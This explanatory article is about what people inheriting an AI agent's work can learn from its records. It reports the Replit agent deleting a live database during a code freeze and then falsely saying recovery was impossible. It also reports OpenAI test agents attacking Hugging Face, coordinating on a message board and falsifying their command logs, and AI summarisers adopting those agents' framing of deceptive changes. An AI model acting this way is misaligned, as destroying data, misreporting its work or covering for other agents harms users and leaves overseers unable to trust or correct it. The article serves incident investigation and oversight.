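The sessions contain very few visible takeovers. Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. In the other 5.5%, about 83 cases, the developer mentioned having personally reverted, patched or finished the work. Tang and colleagues think this undercounts takeovers. A person who closes the chat and starts editing has no reason to tell the agent, so chat logs tend to end where a takeover begins.

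When one session contained an episode, the next session in the same project also contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. Some projects are harder for agents than others, which could explain the whole difference. Either way, a successor who restarts the agent to finish a job after an episode can't count on the new session being free of episodes.

### The Replit database deletion

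In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs applications. According to Fortune (2025), during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable.

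The agent then misinformed Lemkin about what he could recover. In a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that it had told him a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible and every version of the database was gone. He then found that the rollback worked. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also said that there were no automatic backups, although one was available. The reports agree that the agent was wrong but differ on how the data came back. Lemkin credited the rollback, Fortune wrote that he recovered the data manually, and heise online referred to a backup.

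A false claim that recovery is impossible is harder to expose than a false claim of success, because it gives the successor a reason not to attempt the recovery that would disprove it. A successor who reads that the tests pass will probably run them anyway before going further. Lemkin seems to have accepted the agent's account for a while, since he later told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he "would have challenged that".

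He could have checked it against a source the agent had not written. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback included database changes. However, it described the effect on the development environment, and the deletion had affected live data. Replit began automatically separating development and live databases only after the incident. The documentation therefore gave him good reason to try a rollback but did not guarantee that it would work. Replit's more recent guide, *Data recovery*, lists a separate recovery method for each kind of database.

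The agent also apologized, calling the deletion a catastrophic failure and saying it had panicked on seeing an empty database. Its admission of the deletion was accurate, but its statement about recovery was false, and a reader could not have told them apart by tone. The explanation about panic, which the agent gave when questioned, is even weaker evidence.

The details of the agent's statements come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The Register's report, archived in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), presents even the deletion as his claim, but Masad's statement confirms the deletion. Lemkin described the application as a demo and put his loss at about 100 hours of work, according to heise online. One case can show that an agent may misstate whether damage is reversible and that a user may believe it, but it can't show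 how often either happens.

### Rebuilding the Hugging Face incident

A much larger reconstruction took place in August 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and had coordinated through a shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the investigators tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Like people taking over an agent's task, they had to learn from records about events they hadn't watched, though they didn't have to continue the agents' work.

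They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had an export of about 1.2 million entries from the message board, many of them pieces of larger files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a two-million-token transcript would take a person more than 100 hours to read.

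The investigators therefore had other AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents looked for patterns and selected a small number of passages for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. To put events in order, the team traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them. The transcripts recorded when each run started and ended but not when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times.

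The investigators' most useful step for anyone who inherits records was to test whether the records were complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI's own search later found six, and its larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

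OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. When the investigators repeated the test, the agents in the enlarged collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that the collection captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

The first collection was incomplete because whoever chose it had a particular idea of what mattered. A successor can run a small version of the same test by picking a few changed files or database records at random and looking for the log entry that records each change. If a change has no entry, either the log has a gap or something else made the change.

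More data also corrected the investigators' interpretation. They had taken a recurring word in the messages to mean a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The error was in understanding the word, since they had not missed any message at Level 1.

Wijk and colleagues say they had to rely substantially on their AI readers, which were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the team took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check.

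The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change an innocent-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. Data/frame theory would predict that people adopt another's frame in this way. A successor who asks a model to summarise a transcript may therefore get the first agent's view of the problem secondhand. The investigators also couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the readers. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model as the readers.

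Even the logs were not fully trustworthy, because in roughly 7% of the transcripts agents had falsified parts of the record of a command or its result. Every instance the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler changes. This is one more reason to check the files and the running system as well as the logs, although nothing in the incident suggests that whoever takes over from a coding agent will often encounter falsified logs.

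The investigators said they were less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand, though they also thought they could not have done the work in six days without AI help. They had interviewed about nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR's list of what a thorough investigation needs includes the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. Someone who takes over from an everyday coding agent can often do this by giving the same model the original request in a copy of the project and seeing whether it makes the same assumption.
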